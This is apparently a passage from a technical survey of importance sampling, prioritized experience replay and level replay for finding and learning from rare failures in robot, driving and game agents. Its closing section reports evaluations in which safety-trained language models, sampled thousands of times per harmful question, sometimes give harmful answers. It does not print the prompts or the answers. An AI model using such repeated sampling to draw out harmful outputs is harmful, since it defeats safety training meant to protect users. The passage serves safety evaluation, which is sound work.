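Suppose 1% of poses are awkward and lead to a fall once in 100 runs, while the rest lead to a fall once in a million. The square-root rule draws the awkward poses about half the time, and estimating the overall rate to within 10% takes about 39,000 runs, compared with 990,000 from the nominal distribution. Drawing in proportion to p·f would pick awkward poses 99% of the time but would also need 990,000 runs, because the few falls from ordinary poses would have very large weights. Sampling in proportion to p·f always takes as many runs as sampling from the nominal distribution, as long as every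 pose has some chance of a fall.

The tester can sample from q without a formula for it by drawing a pose from p, accepting it with probability √f, and otherwise drawing again. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, this method took 15,000 runs for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for the driving game instead of 11,000.

The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never fell in ordinary tests, so those tests could not rank them. Sampling from the network's proposal soon produced falls in the weak ones, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. The final version was not the safest, because the failure rate rose and fell throughout training.

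### Do strong and weak agents fail in the same places?

This approach assumes that the final agent's failures resemble those of earlier agents. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal case as f(x, agent) = g(x) · h(agent), where g measures how difficult the condition is and h how weak the agent is. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, the network learns g about 100 times faster from the early agent. Even a large error in h does no harm, because multiplying every f by the same number changes neither the ranking of conditions nor the proposal.

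If the final agent has a new weakness, the network gives a low f to the situations that expose it, and the proposal misses them, as with the robot's falls to the left. The researchers checked for this with 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes, more than a tester could run on a real robot. As a precaution, their humanoid network gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike those in its data. They also suggest running ordinary tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

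More direct evidence comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, who reran conditions from three training logs with the final agent. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright, and steering a small car from camera images. Their counts imply these approximate rates:

| Task | Logged failures that failed again | Logged successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
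| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Steering from images | 62% | 6% |

The final agent is therefore at least ten times as likely to fail from a start where an earlier agent failed as from one where an earlier agent succeeded, which supports the assumption. But the earlier successes are so numerous that their starts account for between 30% and 57% of the final agent's failures. Some of these changes in outcome are due to chance, because the same start can end differently from one run to the next.

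Their own predictor learns from every step in the log, not only from each episode's outcome, and simulates how an episode would unfold. With 50 tests for the parking agent, it found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best rival predictor and 0.5 for random testing. In the steering task, a search that started from known failures got stuck. About 37 of its 50 tests failed, but 33 of those exactly repeated logged failures.

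### The best proposal for training

Uesato and colleagues used the predictor only for testing. They also trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the nominal ones, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. Work by He and colleagues uses a predictor to choose training data, extending dense learning from cars to walking robots and robot arms.

Their ideal proposal is the one proportional to p times the size of the gradient, and a short calculation shows why. Let g(x) be the gradient from condition x and |g(x)| its size. The trainer draws x from q and uses (p/q)·g as an estimate of the average gradient, G. Added up over all the policy's parameters, the variance of this estimate is

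Σ p(x)² |g(x)|² / q(x) − |G|²

Only the first term depends on q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives it a lower limit:

(Σ p|g|)² = (Σ (p|g|/√q) · √q)² ≤ (Σ p²|g|²/q) · (Σ q)

The probabilities q add up to 1, so the first term is at least (Σ p|g|)². It reaches that limit when p|g|/√q is proportional to √q, that is, when q is proportional to p|g|. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015) proved this for any quantity with several components in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, and *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) also credits two other groups with the result. If the gradient varies between runs under the same condition, its root-mean-square size replaces |g|. The square-root rule follows because a result that is 1 with probability f and 0 otherwise has a root-mean-square of √f.

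Suppose a hazard occurs in one episode in 1,000 and produces a gradient of size 100, while other episodes produce gradients of size 1. The first term is 11.0 under the nominal distribution. The best proposal draws the hazard 9% of the time and reduces the term to 1.2. Drawing the hazard 90% of the time reduces it only to 10.0, hardly better than no oversampling, because the few ordinary episodes then have large weights.

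Measuring gradient sizes takes a lot of computation, and in a simulator the trainer has to run an episode to learn whether it was worth running. Alain and colleagues used other machines to continually recompute the gradient size of every example in a fixed dataset while one machine trained the model. The scores were always slightly out of date, but in all their experiments the variance was lower than with uniform sampling, though higher than the ideal.

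### A risk score in place of the gradient

He et al. use a network that predicts whether the current policy will fail. They call it a criticality world model, though it predicts only the risk of failure, not what the robot or its surroundings will do. It learns from runs of the policy being improved, and in the two longest experiments they give it new runs after each round of training.

The networks are small, with between 321 and about a million parameters, and can score 10,000 conditions in less than half a millisecond. For the walking robot, the inputs are its state, the height of the ground around it and a possible bump or dip. Only the last four steps before a fall count as examples of failure, and the training data omits nearly all the steps from successful runs because they would otherwise far outnumber the failures. The output therefore ranks conditions by risk but is not a true probability.

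The proposal mixes this score with a uniform share:

q(x) = (1 − ε) · κ(x) / Σκ + ε / n

Here n is the number of candidate conditions, κ is the risk score or an increasing function of it, and ε is the uniform share, which is 1% for the walking robot. If p is uniform, no weight can exceed 1/ε, which is 100 for the walking robot. For the simulated arm, κ is e raised to three times the score, so the most dangerous push is at most about 20 times as likely as the safest.

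The walking robot and the simulated arm meet a new disturbance at every step, so their importance weights multiply over the episode. When no candidate disturbance scores above a cutoff, the simulator samples uniformly for that step, which gives the step a weight of 1. For the arm, the simulator also stops biasing the sampling once the episode's accumulated weight falls below 0.01, and the walking robot has a similar safeguard.

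The designers still had to choose the disturbances, their ranges, and the test for failure. Bumps and dips for the walking robot are at most 10 centimetres high or deep, and the robot fails if it tips too far, hits something hard, gets stuck or runs out of time. The nominal distribution in these experiments is uniform over the candidates, so the reported failure rates apply to the designers' mix of conditions, which would differ from the mix on a real building site.

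Unavoidable falls and near misses can make the risk score a poor guide to gradient size, and He and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two agree. In the experiments where a robot learned from expert demonstrations, they could in principle have computed each demonstration's gradient directly, as Alain and colleagues did for stored examples.

### Correcting by resampling the buffer

He and colleagues store the collected scenes in a buffer and draw training batches from it with probability proportional to p/q, instead of multiplying each update by p/q. A scene with twice the p/q of another is drawn twice as often.

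Suppose there are 10,000 candidate scenes, 100 of them hazardous, and the proposal picks a hazardous one half the time. After 1,000 draws, the buffer holds about 500 hazardous draws with a weight of 0.02 and 500 ordinary ones with a weight of 1.98. Resampling by weight brings hazards back to 1% of each batch, their share under p. Random collection would give the same 1%, but from only about ten hazardous scenes, while the guided buffer contains nearly all 100. The guided buffer has about 500 ordinary scenes instead of 990.

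Resampling tends to be steadier than multiplying each update by its weight. If one example has a weight of 50, multiplying makes a single update 50 times as large, which can overshoot. Resampling spreads the same influence over about 50 updates of normal size. In a small value-learning problem, *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) found that weighted updates got worse as the proposal moved away from the target, while resampled ones stayed close to the exact answer. *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (Schlegel, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found that resampling from a replay buffer needed less data and gave less noisy updates than several weighted methods.

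The correction is approximate because the trainer divides the weights by their total in the buffer. That total is random, so the average is slightly biased until the buffer is large.

Resampling also can't supply scenes that the trainer never collected. For the physical arm, He and colleagues chose 100 scenes from 10,000 candidates with a uniform share of 10%. Suppose the risk model assigns almost no risk to a kind of scene that makes up 1% of the candidates. Each draw has a one-in-1,000 chance of picking such a scene, so the buffer has a 90% chance of containing none, and reweighting the other scenes can't replace it. If one gets in, its weight is 10, and that one demonstration fills about a tenth of every batch.

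### Ten critical regions against one

He and colleagues illustrate the value of variety with a calculation. If the trainer averages N gradients whose average correlation is r, the variance is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single gradient repeated N times. Ten independent gradients reduce the variance to 10%, while ten with an average correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to 55%. They have not measured these correlations for their robots.

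They also ran a small experiment in which a network sorted points on a plane into two classes. A left–right rule classified the points correctly except in ten small regions near the boundary. Both training pools supplied 10 exceptional points and 100 ordinary ones per batch. Pool A drew its exceptional points from one region and its ordinary points from ten, while Pool B drew its exceptional points from ten regions and its ordinary points from one.

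| Accuracy on | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| The nine exceptional regions missing from pool A | 45% | 77% |
| Ordinary points | 92% | 71% |

Averaged over ten training runs, pool A's network did worse than guessing on the nine regions it had never seen, although the published averages imply about 99% accuracy on the one it had seen. This is expected, since only pool B contained the other nine. The loss on ordinary points is more informative. Both pools have the same proportion of exceptional points, so correcting the frequencies would not have prevented it. With a fixed budget, collecting more varied hazards means collecting less varied ordinary scenes.

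### A specialist and a fallback

For this reason, He and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a copy of it on the guided data to make a specialist. A gate compares the risk score with a threshold, using the specialist when the score is high and the original policy when it is low.

At every step, the gate for the walking robot checks the highest risk over all 10,000 possible bumps and dips. In the experiments with expert demonstrations, the gate decides once, at the start of each episode. The threshold was chosen in test runs separate from the reported ones. With a threshold of zero, the specialist always acts.

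The five tests were:

- **Walking:** a simulated four-legged robot crosses uneven ground.
- **Pushed arm:** a simulated arm stacks cubes or inserts a peg while forces push on it.
- **LIBERO:** a simulated arm follows written instructions in 40 tasks.
- **RoboTwin:** a simulated two-armed robot does 50 tasks.
- **Physical arm:** a real arm puts a banana on a plate.

The first two used reinforcement learning, for 6 and 17 rounds respectively. The other three used one round of imitation learning, in which failed runs trained only the risk model and the policy learned by copying expert demonstrations from the chosen scenes.

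The controls had the same original policy but trained on randomly collected data, with and without a gate. These are the failure rates:

| Test | Original | Random data | Random data and gate | Specialist alone | Specialist and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (per 10,000) | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.38 | not reported | 1.47 |
| Pushed arm | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
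| RoboTwin | 14.40% | 20.70% | 14.00% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Physical arm | 11.15% | 18.05% | 8.53% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

The full method had the lowest failure rate in every test, but the first two rows exaggerate its advantage over random data. The random-data controls ran for only three rounds on walking and 12 on the pushed arm, and the table gives their best round. Within those rounds, the specialist's best failure rates were 2.48 per 10,000 for walking and 2.34% for the pushed arm.

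### How much of the gain comes from the gate

The pushed arm gives the clearest evidence for guided training, because its threshold was zero and the specialist acted alone. After 12 rounds, the guided agent failed in 2.34% of runs, compared with 3.36% for the agent trained on random data. Nearly all of that difference came from peg insertion, where the failure rates were 2.91% and 4.77%. In cube stacking, the agent trained on random data did slightly better from the sixth round to the tenth, and the two agents finished with similar failure rates.

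For the walking robot, six rounds of training with the threshold at 0.8 lowered the failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 1.47 without further training. The threshold change accounts for about 45% of the total improvement. The lower threshold let the specialist act more often, so 0.8 had apparently been too high.

On the physical arm, the specialist alone improved on the original, from 11.15% to 6.05%. This was 69% of the total gain, and the gate accounted for the other 31%.

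In LIBERO and RoboTwin, the specialists acting alone did worse than the original policies, so guided training helped only when combined with the gate. In RoboTwin, the gate sent 124 of 1,000 episodes to the specialist. The specialist succeeded in 19 where the original policy had failed and failed in 8 where the original had succeeded. On the same 124 episodes, the policy trained on random data gained 16 and lost 13. The specialist's net gain was 11 episodes and the other policy's was 3, so the choice of training data made a difference of 8 episodes in 1,000.

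Further training on random data made the policy much worse than the original on both RoboTwin and the physical arm. This weak control makes the guided method look better, and some of that method's advantage may come from damaging the policy less. With only one training run per method, it is hard to separate this effect from luck.

### Weak evidence from the real robot

The physical arm had the largest relative improvement but the least reliable evidence. He et al. drew its 50 test scenes from a proposal distribution and weighted the results, giving an effective sample size of 12.4. The 95% intervals are 6.2% to 16.7% for the original policy and 1.3% to 6.6% for the full method. The difference between the full method and random data with a gate is 4.8 points, with an interval of 0 to 9.9. The risk model was trained on only 99 labelled runs, with none held back to check its predictions.

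The LIBERO result is also uncertain when compared with the gated control. The difference is 0.28 points, and its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.67.

The risk model selects the training scenes, controls the gate and, for the walking robot and the physical arm, also selects the test scenes. If it fails to predict a kind of failure, that failure is less likely to appear in training, trigger the gate or show up in the tests. For the physical arm, 10% of the test scenes are sampled uniformly, which is about five in 50. The walking robot is better protected against this problem because its simulator samples uniformly whenever the model predicts no risky bumps or dips, and its tests covered about 120,000 runs.

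In LIBERO and RoboTwin, the gate also uses the exact state of the simulated scene, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. The risk model needs its own training data too. For LIBERO, it was trained on 40,000 generated scenes, while the specialist was trained on 1,000 selected demonstrations.

He and colleagues did not run the method without resampling, so it is unclear whether the correction helped. It may not suit this design, because resampling makes the specialist train mostly on ordinary scenes, which the gate normally sends to the original policy. The specialist needs to see the right frequencies within the risky scenes, but the balance between risky and ordinary scenes matters much less. The case for correction is stronger for the pushed arm, where the specialist handles everything. Testing both kinds of robot with and without resampling would show whether it helps.

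## Prioritized replay of transitions and of whole levels

He and colleagues drew stored robot scenes in proportion to p/q, which reduced hazards to their true share of each training batch. In prioritized replay, the trainer instead starts with a store of experience in which hazards are scarce and draws them more often than they occurred.

### The replay buffer

A replay buffer stores transitions, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state for a single step. The trainer updates the network on small random batches from the buffer instead of only on the latest step. Mixing steps from different moments makes training more stable, and storing them lets a rare experience contribute to more than one update.

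DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen image, stored its latest million transitions. After every four new steps it drew 32 of them uniformly at random, so it used each transition about eight times before newer ones replaced it. If one step in 10,000 is a crash, the buffer holds about 100 crashes, and about one batch in 300 contains one. If the agent then stops crashing, after a million more steps the buffer holds no crashes for it to learn from.

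### Priority from surprise

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, drew transitions according to how badly the network had predicted them. Their measure is the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the network's current estimate and the target r + γV(s′). A crash that the network did not predict has a large error. Each transition i gets a priority dᵢ, equal to |δᵢ| plus a small constant, and the trainer draws it with probability

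P(i) = dᵢ^α / Σ dₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0 every transition is equally likely to be drawn, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority is twice as likely to be drawn. New transitions get the highest priority seen so far, so the trainer is likely to use each of them soon. The trainer recomputes a transition's priority only when it draws that transition.

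The nominal distribution here is uniform over the N stored transitions, and P(i) is the proposal. The importance weight is therefore 1/(N·P(i)), which Schaul and colleagues raise to a power β:

wᵢ = (1 / (N·P(i)))^β

Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, of which 10 are crashes with priority 50 and the rest have priority 1. With α = 0.6, each crash contributes 50^0.6, or about 10.5, to the sum that normalizes the sampling probabilities. The trainer draws each crash 10.4 times as often as under uniform replay, and 28% of 32-transition batches contain at least one crash instead of 3%. At β = 1, each crash has a weight of 0.097, so its total influence is the same as under uniform replay. At β = 0.4, its weight is 0.39 and its total influence is about four times that under uniform replay.

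Prioritized replay still helps when its updates are fully corrected, because ten small updates are steadier than one big one, as in the resampling of robot scenes. It also reduces the random variation between batches. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's output is proportional to δ, so sampling in proportion to |δ| is close to the ideal proposal for training, which samples in proportion to gradient size. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves that this scheme, which makes every corrected update the same size, has the lowest variance of any scheme with the same average gradient.

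Schaul and colleagues raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training. They expected a small bias to do little harm early on, when the policy and the learning targets are changing anyway. An unbiased estimate matters most near the end, when the values should settle. In a few games they tried full correction throughout training, which slowed early learning but reduced the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy.

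The published algorithm also divides the weights in each batch by the largest one, so that weights can only shrink an update. This makes the correction inexact. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) point out in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* that with a batch of one transition, the weight would always be 1, whatever β is.

Even an exact correction (β = 1) restores only the buffer's frequencies. If the simulator filled the buffer from a proposal that made crashes 100 times too common, the agent still learns as if crashes were that common. To correct for this, the trainer also has to multiply each update by the simulator's p/q.

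### The Atari result

In 2015 prioritized replay set a new record on the Atari games. Added to DQN, it raised the score in 41 of 49 games and the median score from 48% to 106% of a human player's. That version used no importance weights and lowered α to zero during training. A version with importance weights, added to the stronger Double DQN, raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%. Overall, agents learned about twice as fast with prioritized replay.

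These results provide little evidence about rare disasters, because the program clipped every reward and every error to between −1 and 1, so losing 1,000 points counted the same as losing one.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of rare hazards. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the examples of five digits from a handwritten-digit dataset, then trained a network with uncorrected prioritized sampling. On a balanced test it did nearly as well as a network trained with a hundredfold weight on the rare digits. Nobody had to specify which digits were rare, because the network kept getting them wrong and they were therefore sampled more often.

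### Stale priorities

The trainer updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, so a low priority tends to last. Suppose a transition's error falls to 1% of the typical error. With α = 0.6, the trainer draws it about 6% as often as a typical transition, which means an average of 0.5 draws instead of eight during its stay in the buffer. The trainer will probably never draw it again, even if later updates make the network's prediction wrong.

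Schaul and colleagues were aware of this and suggested a bonus for transitions that had not been replayed for a long time. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) lists outdated priorities as one of the method's two main weaknesses. LaBER, described in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022), avoids outdated priorities by drawing a large batch, computing fresh gradient sizes for all of it, and keeping a small batch chosen by those sizes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that without regular updates the replay distribution becomes "a historical artifact". The basic formulas remain in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates them for training language models.

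### When chance looks like a lesson

A large error can also come from bad luck that the network cannot learn to predict. In the two-road example, the short road pays 10, or −190 on the 1% of trips with the hidden hazard, and the long road always pays 6. Even when the network's estimate for the short road is exactly right, at 8, each hazard trip has an error of 198 and each ordinary trip an error of 2. With α = 0.6, the trainer still draws each hazard trip about 16 times as often as each ordinary one, although the network has nothing left to learn from it.

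Without full correction this also moves the estimate. If the priorities are up to date, the estimate Q settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.99 · (10 − Q)^k = 0.01 · (Q + 190)^k, where k = 1 + α(1 − β)

| β (with α = 0.6) | Estimated value of the short road | Road the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | Long (wrong) |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | Long (wrong) |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | About even |
| 1 | 8 | Short (right) |

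Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested the reverse of this problem. One action always paid 2, and the other paid 100 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. By the same formula, an agent with β = 0.4 should overvalue the gamble and keep taking it. With β fixed at 0.4, an agent using prioritized replay earned 0.95 less, averaged over training, than one using a corrected version, which is almost the full difference of 1 between the two actions' average rewards. With β fixed at 1, the gap disappeared.

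Prioritized replay revisits some state-action pairs more than others, which is usually why people use it, but it also revisits the extreme outcomes of a given pair more than the ordinary ones. Their correction keeps only the first effect. They use the priorities to pick a transition, then replace it with a random one from all the stored transitions with the same state and action. The short road would still get extra replay, but only 1% of those replays would show the hazard.

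They also tried this on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, each positive reward had a 2% chance of dropping by 30 points and otherwise rose slightly, so the average stayed the same. A screen image rarely repeats exactly, so they used a compression network to group similar screens. These are the scores averaged over training, measured in games without the penalties:

| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | Prioritized replay with the swap |
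|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Rare, heavy losses ruined ordinary prioritized replay in four of the five games. The swap repaired most of the damage, but it was rarely better than uniform replay and was clearly worse in Freeway. The test puts prioritized replay at a disadvantage, because the losses were purely random and the best response was to ignore them. The learning rates also came from the games without penalties, and a smaller rate might have helped. By contrast, the error on a hazard the agent can see coming shrinks once the network has learned to predict it.

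Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed the priority itself. They trained ten predictors side by side, each of which learns a whole distribution of returns, and set the priority to

½ · ln(1 + E/A)

Here E is the part of the error that learning could remove, estimated from the distance to the target and the disagreement among the predictors, and A is the variance of the outcomes themselves. On 57 Atari games, the median score was higher than with ordinary priorities, even when the ordinary version had the same ten predictors. Each game was run only three times.

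This lowers the priority of noisy situations overall, but it doesn't fix the imbalance within one. On the short road, A is 396. The distance to the target uses the transition's own outcome, so once the estimate is right, a hazard trip has a priority of ½ · ln(1 + 198²/396), or 2.3, and an ordinary trip has 0.005. The hazard trip's priority is still much higher, by an even larger factor than before. The swap and the new priority address different problems, and a trainer could use both.

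### Replaying whole levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, applied the same idea to the simulator. A level is one version of the environment, such as a particular maze, that the simulator can rebuild from a number called a seed. The trainer doesn't reuse old transitions. It replays a level by running a new episode there with the current policy, so the method needs no control over how the simulator builds levels. Each episode goes as follows:

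1. Choose between a new level and one the agent has already played. Replays become more common as the supply of new levels runs out.
2. For a replay, usually pick a level by its score. With a small probability ρ, pick one in proportion to how long ago the agent last played it.
3. Run the episode and use it to train the policy.
4. Set the level's score to the average size of the gap between the predicted and achieved returns over the episode.

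The second rule in step 2 deals with stale scores, and training improved only when the trainer used both rules. Levels are ranked by score, and at the published setting the chance of picking a level is proportional to (1/rank)^10. The first-ranked level is therefore 1,024 times as likely to be picked as the second until the scores change.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, agents trained with prioritized replay on 200 levels per game scored 28% higher on unseen levels than agents that sampled the training levels uniformly. The gain was statistically significant in 10 games. In a maze task, training with prioritized replay shifted toward harder levels on its own, and an agent trained this way on 6,000 levels learned more than one trained on levels sampled uniformly from all four billion. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses the same combination of score and staleness.

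The cross-entropy method keeps returning to impossible levels. In level replay, however, the network soon predicts failure on such a level correctly, so the gap closes and the level drops down the ranking. The same happens to a level that the agent could survive with skills it doesn't yet have. Only the staleness rule brings such levels back, which may not happen often if ρ is 10% and the list is long.

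### Levels that hide information

Prioritized level replay uses no importance weights. This does no harm if the agent can see everything that matters about a level, because weights change the best policy only when the agent must choose an action without knowing which of several conditions it faces. The 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues on black ice also includes a simpler experiment that shows what happens when the agent cannot see something that matters about a level.

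The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them is right, and nothing in the level shows which. The apple is right in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is right in 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always eating the apple gives an average reward of 2.1 and always eating the banana gives 3.0, so the banana is the better choice. It remains better as long as the apple is right in fewer than 77% of levels.

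An agent that has learned to eat the banana gets nothing on apple levels, so those levels seem to have the most to teach. The curriculum fills with them, and once their share passes 77%, the apple becomes the better choice in training. The agent switches, and banana levels then seem more useful. In the experiment, the best fruit kept changing with the curriculum, and plain level replay did worst of the methods tested. Ordinary sampling kept the fruit at its true odds, but average return plateaued at about 1 because the agent rarely got through the longer levels. The best method let the curriculum choose the rooms but redrew the fruit at its true odds, and that agent settled on the banana and solved longer levels.

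### Redrawing the future

If the hidden condition is redrawn at the start of a level, the curriculum can no longer choose it. This doesn't matter for the fruit, which has no effect until the last step, but an agent has to experience skids to learn to handle them. SAMPLR, the corrected curriculum from the section on road intersections, therefore keeps the icy tracks that the curriculum chose. It redraws only the ice still ahead, and does so in the second simulator, from which the agent learns.

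The redraw depends on what the car has met so far. In the true distribution, each track has its own ice rate, which averages 1/16 and is usually low. After a car has crossed n stretches of road and found ice on k of them, the expected rate for the rest of the track is (1 + k)/(16 + n). If it found no ice in 20 stretches, the expected rate is 2.8%. If the curriculum chose a very icy track and the car found ice on 12 of 20, the expected rate is 36%. The second simulator draws the ice ahead using probabilities like these.

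Jiang and colleagues prove that if this training reaches equilibrium, the policy is close to optimal under the true odds, even in rare conditions. Training on ordinary samples guarantees this only on average. The results fit the theory. At the true mixture of ice rates, SAMPLR scored within two points of the method that redrew the ice only at the start. It led that method by 30 points with ice on 20% of the track, by 120 with 40%, and by 78 with 60%. A track with more than 40% ice occurs about once in 2,100 under the true distribution, so SAMPLR improved performance on a rare hazard without measurably reducing it in ordinary conditions.

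The method requires a simulator that the trainer can set to any state, and the true probabilities of whatever is hidden in the level. In this experiment the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. If the trainer had to learn the model from data, errors in the model would carry over to the agent.

### Keeping old failures

A fixed-size buffer holds fewer failures as the agent improves. If one step in 100 leads to a fall early in training, a buffer of a million steps contains about 10,000 such steps. When the rate drops to one in 100,000, the same buffer soon contains about ten. Some methods make this worse. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) warns that one method, which favours recent transitions with small errors, risks discarding older data that is still valuable.

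*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps failures in a separate buffer. It trains a safety critic, a network that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet over a short horizon (half a second worked best). When predicted safety drops too low, a shield makes the smallest change to the robot's action that should keep it safe. Steps followed by a fall within the horizon go into the unsafe buffer and the rest into the safe one. Each batch takes 80% of its examples from the unsafe buffer, so safe steps from the improving policy can't crowd out the old falls.

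Only the critic learns from these buffers. The policy trains on fresh episodes, so the oversampling affects it only through the shield. But the critic's probabilities are distorted because the oversampling isn't corrected with importance weights. If one step in 1,000 is really unsafe, taking 80% of each batch from the unsafe buffer multiplies the odds of a fall by about 4,000, and a state with a true risk of 0.1% gets a predicted risk of 80%. The ranking of states should stay the same, but the shield's cutoff has to account for the inflated probabilities.

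Old failures also come from an old policy, so a state from which the robot fell last week may be safe for it now. In the DreamTest experiments described earlier, the final parking agent failed from only about 40% of the starts where earlier versions had failed. An unsafe buffer that keeps every old fall could therefore make the shield too cautious.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls. On flat ground with random shoves, their critic missed 8% of falls, compared with 17% for SafeFall, and gave about 0.6 seconds of warning, compared with 0.24. It also raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2% for SafeFall. Oversampling falls should increase both correct warnings and false alarms, but the two methods also differ in how they label examples and in their use of several networks. None of these comparisons isolates the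 effect of the separate buffers.

### Hazards that never entered the buffer

Schaul and colleagues took the contents of the buffer as given. In their demonstration, an agent must choose the right one of two actions up to 16 times in a row to earn the only reward. They filled the buffer by running every possible sequence of actions, so the one success was certain to be among its 131,070 transitions. Prioritized replay learned the values with far fewer updates than uniform replay. But an agent acting at random would have needed about 65,000 episodes on average to reach that success for the first time, and prioritized replay would not have shortened the wait.

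A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes is missing from 61% of training runs of 5,000 episodes, whatever α and β are. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* identifies this kind of insufficient coverage as the second weakness of the method. When one crash does get into the buffer, the trainer can draw it a hundred times, but the speed and angle are the same each time. Level replay does a little better because the agent can act differently each time it returns to a level, though the layout stays the same.

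To raise the number of different crashes, the trainer has to change how the simulator draws its conditions, as in the earlier sections, and can then apply prioritized replay to the results. Replay alone can only repeat what the first draw happened to include. If a type of level makes up one in 10,000, a set of 200 training levels, as in the Procgen tests, has a 2% chance of including it.

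## Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a finished response is an episode. A response can go wrong because of the prompt or because of an unlucky series of draws.

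Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one response in a million. A test of 1,000 responses has a 0.1% chance of including one, and a test of 100,000 has a 9.5% chance. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about three million responses. A deployed model that answers a million queries a day would give dangerous instructions once a day on average, and one that answers a billion would do so 1,000 times a day.

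Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it instead sampled 10,000 random answers per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A separate language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the questions by mistake. The Olmo figure suggests the judge made fewer mistakes than that, but some of the rise could still be false alarms.

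A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always triggers the failure, or that every prompt triggers it once in a million responses. In the first case the proposal has to change the prompts, and the importance weight is p/q for the prompt alone because the model's token probabilities cancel. In the second case the proposal has to change how the model samples its responses, so the weight is the product, over all tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the proposal's. Language models output these probabilities exactly, so the product is easy to compute, but a response of several hundred tokens is a very long episode.

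### Searching for prompts that trigger a word

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the first case in small models with one, two or four layers. The models always output the most probable next token, so only the prompt was random. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would come next. Wu and Hilton chose tokens whose probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion random prompts, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, and plain sampling with that many runs usually gives an estimate of zero.

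The first of the two importance-sampling methods still samples the prompt's tokens independently but changes how often each one appears. It uses gradients to estimate s, each token's average effect on the target's score at each position, and multiplies the token's nominal probability by exp(s/T), where T controls the strength of the bias. These effects depend on which prompts the method samples, so it re-estimates them in rounds, much like the cross-entropy method.

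The second method gives a whole prompt x a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score after that prompt. It can therefore favour combinations of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end of the prompt. It samples prompts by Markov chain Monte Carlo, changing one token at a time.

Two extrapolation methods use random prompts instead of searching for ones that trigger the target output. The simpler method records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each prompt, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates the chance of a gap of zero. The other splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second, so n prompts yield n² synthetic states.

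Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The pairing method came third, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant every time. Sampling tokens independently worked better on the smaller models and Markov chain Monte Carlo on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Nobody would have such tokens for a real catastrophe, so the estimates would go uncorrected and would probably be less accurate.

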